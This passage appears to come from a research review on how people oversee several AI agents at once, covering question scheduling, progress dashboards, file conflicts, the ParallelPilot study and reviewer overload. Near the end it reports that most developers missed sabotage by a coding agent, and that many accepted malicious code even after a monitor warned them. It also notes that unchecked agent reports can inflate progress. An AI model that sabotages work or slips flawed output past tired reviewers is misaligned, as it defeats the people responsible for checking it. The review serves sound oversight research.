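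An agent working confidently on the wrong thing may not raise an alert. The drone operators who had to step in only for exceptions still lost time to problems they hadn't noticed.

Even when every agent correctly reports that it needs help, someone has to decide which to help first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment. One is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The paper proves that no method of scoring each task separately always gives the best order, because that order depends on which other tasks are waiting.

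For example, suppose an operator can answer one question every five minutes. Agent A has no other work to do while it waits, and it incurs a penalty of 2 units for every five minutes until it finishes. Agent B has ten minutes of other work it can do while it waits, and its penalty is 3 units per five minutes. Agent C's question is so urgent that the operator always answers it first.

| Questions waiting | Order of answers | Cost of A and B |
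|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, then B | 2 + 6 = **8** |
| A and B | B, then A | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| A, B and C | C, A, B | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| A, B and C | C, B, A | 6 + 6 = **12** |

Without C in the queue, the person should answer A before B, because B has other work to keep it busy for ten minutes. Adding C means the person should answer B before A, even though nothing about A or B has changed. A dashboard that scores each agent's urgency separately can't show this change in order.

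Wang, Liu and Wang propose a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. The method also lets an agent withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. They tested it in simulations and with AI agents doing purchasing tasks, but not with people, who might find a constantly changing order hard to follow.

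### Summaries for picking work up again

When a person returns to an agent, the summary should cover what the agent was trying to do, what it has done since the last visit, and what is left. In *Project Progress Desk*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a screen that gives each of about three dozen coding projects one row, with a progress bar and a color that marks blockers and pending decisions. Opening a project shows its unfinished work, the approaches agents have already tried, and how each turned out. In one hardware project, this history showed that only one of two implementations met the timing requirement, so the team kept that one.

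The progress bar is based on "receipts", which are agents' reports of what they finished, with the supporting files attached. The software accepts a receipt only if it matches the project's checklist and the files haven't changed since the agent listed them. For example, if test runs make up 30% of a project and an agent reports that completed runs have risen from 17 to 23 out of 30, the bar rises by six percentage points. Progress backed by receipts appears in a dark shade, and earlier estimates appear in a lighter one.

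The file check can't verify that the agent ran the right tests or counted them correctly, so the bar could rise steadily on work that somebody will have to redo. About 30 members of the lab use the screen, but Ye and colleagues have not yet compared it with an ordinary project table.

### When agents get in each other's way

Several agents can also conflict by changing the same thing. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, studied a version of this problem in which pairs of people used tablets to direct nine shared robots to move boxes. If both people gave orders for the same box, the system followed the later order. One version of the display let a person lock a box, which warned the partner with a red icon on their screen but did not warn the robots. The 18 participants said they understood their partner's intentions best with the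 fullest display and worst with no feedback, but most workload ratings did not differ significantly.

For coding agents, the shared object is usually a file. One developer Long and colleagues interviewed found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Their tool, ParallelPilot, looks for such conflicts before the agents start. In their example, a fix to page numbering and a new export feature would both change tickets.py, so the tool recommends doing them in sequence. It also finds tasks that depend on each other without sharing a file, such as tests that need to know how many times a program should retry.

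Users can't tell from a plan that an agent will later edit a file nobody expected it to touch. ParallelPilot lists the files each agent has touched, but the user has to notice when two lists overlap. Since software can record file changes as they happen, a live alert for two agents editing the same file should be feasible.

### ParallelPilot in use

ParallelPilot combines several of these devices. Besides the planner, it has a logger that keeps a full record of each agent's session, a medium-length account and a brief summary. A dashboard sorts the tasks into "Done", "Running Now" and "Next". When an agent has a question, its card turns yellow, blinks and shows the question, and one click opens the agent's window.

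Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers from their company, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six tasks on a small app with ParallelPilot, and 20 minutes for six tasks on another app with ordinary coding tools. The researchers varied the order of the two conditions and which app went with each.

| | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
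|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, out of 6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Developers who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Own interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

ParallelPilot did clearly better in the first five rows, while the differences in the last two are small enough to be due to chance. With ParallelPilot, developers were much better at knowing when an agent needed them, but no more confident that they could steer the agent. Some explained that their old routine of checking each window had kept them familiar with the work, and one described giving up their own mental picture of it.

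The study can't show which part of ParallelPilot helped. The planner used a capable AI model to divide up the work, which might have sped things up even without the dashboard. Twenty-minute sessions are a poor test of returning to an agent after a long absence. The developers also did not have to review the code.

### Do people miss more errors?

We expect operators to get worse at detecting errors as they follow more agents, because each agent gets less attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation". It argues, plausibly but without measurements, that a team of agents can produce work faster than people can review it, and that reviewers then trust the output too much, approve requests by reflex, and eventually lose the skills needed to judge the work.

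In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who used AI under time pressure prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI produced the result. One said they became "mindless" once they knew the AI was doing a good job. Running more agents adds to the time pressure, but in the researchers' programming experiment, each person worked with only one agent.

An alert may not be enough to stop operators from accepting an agent's harmful work. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

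*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) provides the closest figures for a team of agents. It traces who introduced, caught and fixed each error while a person and several AI agents ran X-ray experiments. The person caught 12% of the agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The person often found problems that called for scientific judgment, especially by looking at plots, while the agents tended to find theirs in code and logs. This suggests that a display for a team should show results so that a person can spot those that make no physical sense.

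The record covers only errors that somebody caught, so these percentages don't measure how many were missed. They also don't show the effect of adding agents, because the experiments were not a controlled comparison of team sizes. AgentGUI, the display that made single runs easier to search, can also show a whole fleet as workers at desks in a pixel-art office, but Zhao and colleagues tested people only on questions about one run at a time.

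None of these studies of AI agents both varied the number of agents and counted the errors that people missed. Researchers could do this by planting the same errors in the work of one, three or five agents and giving each person the same total time. ParallelPilot would be a good system to test this way. Its users ran about one more agent at a time and finished more tasks, but Long and colleagues did not measure how accurately users checked the work.
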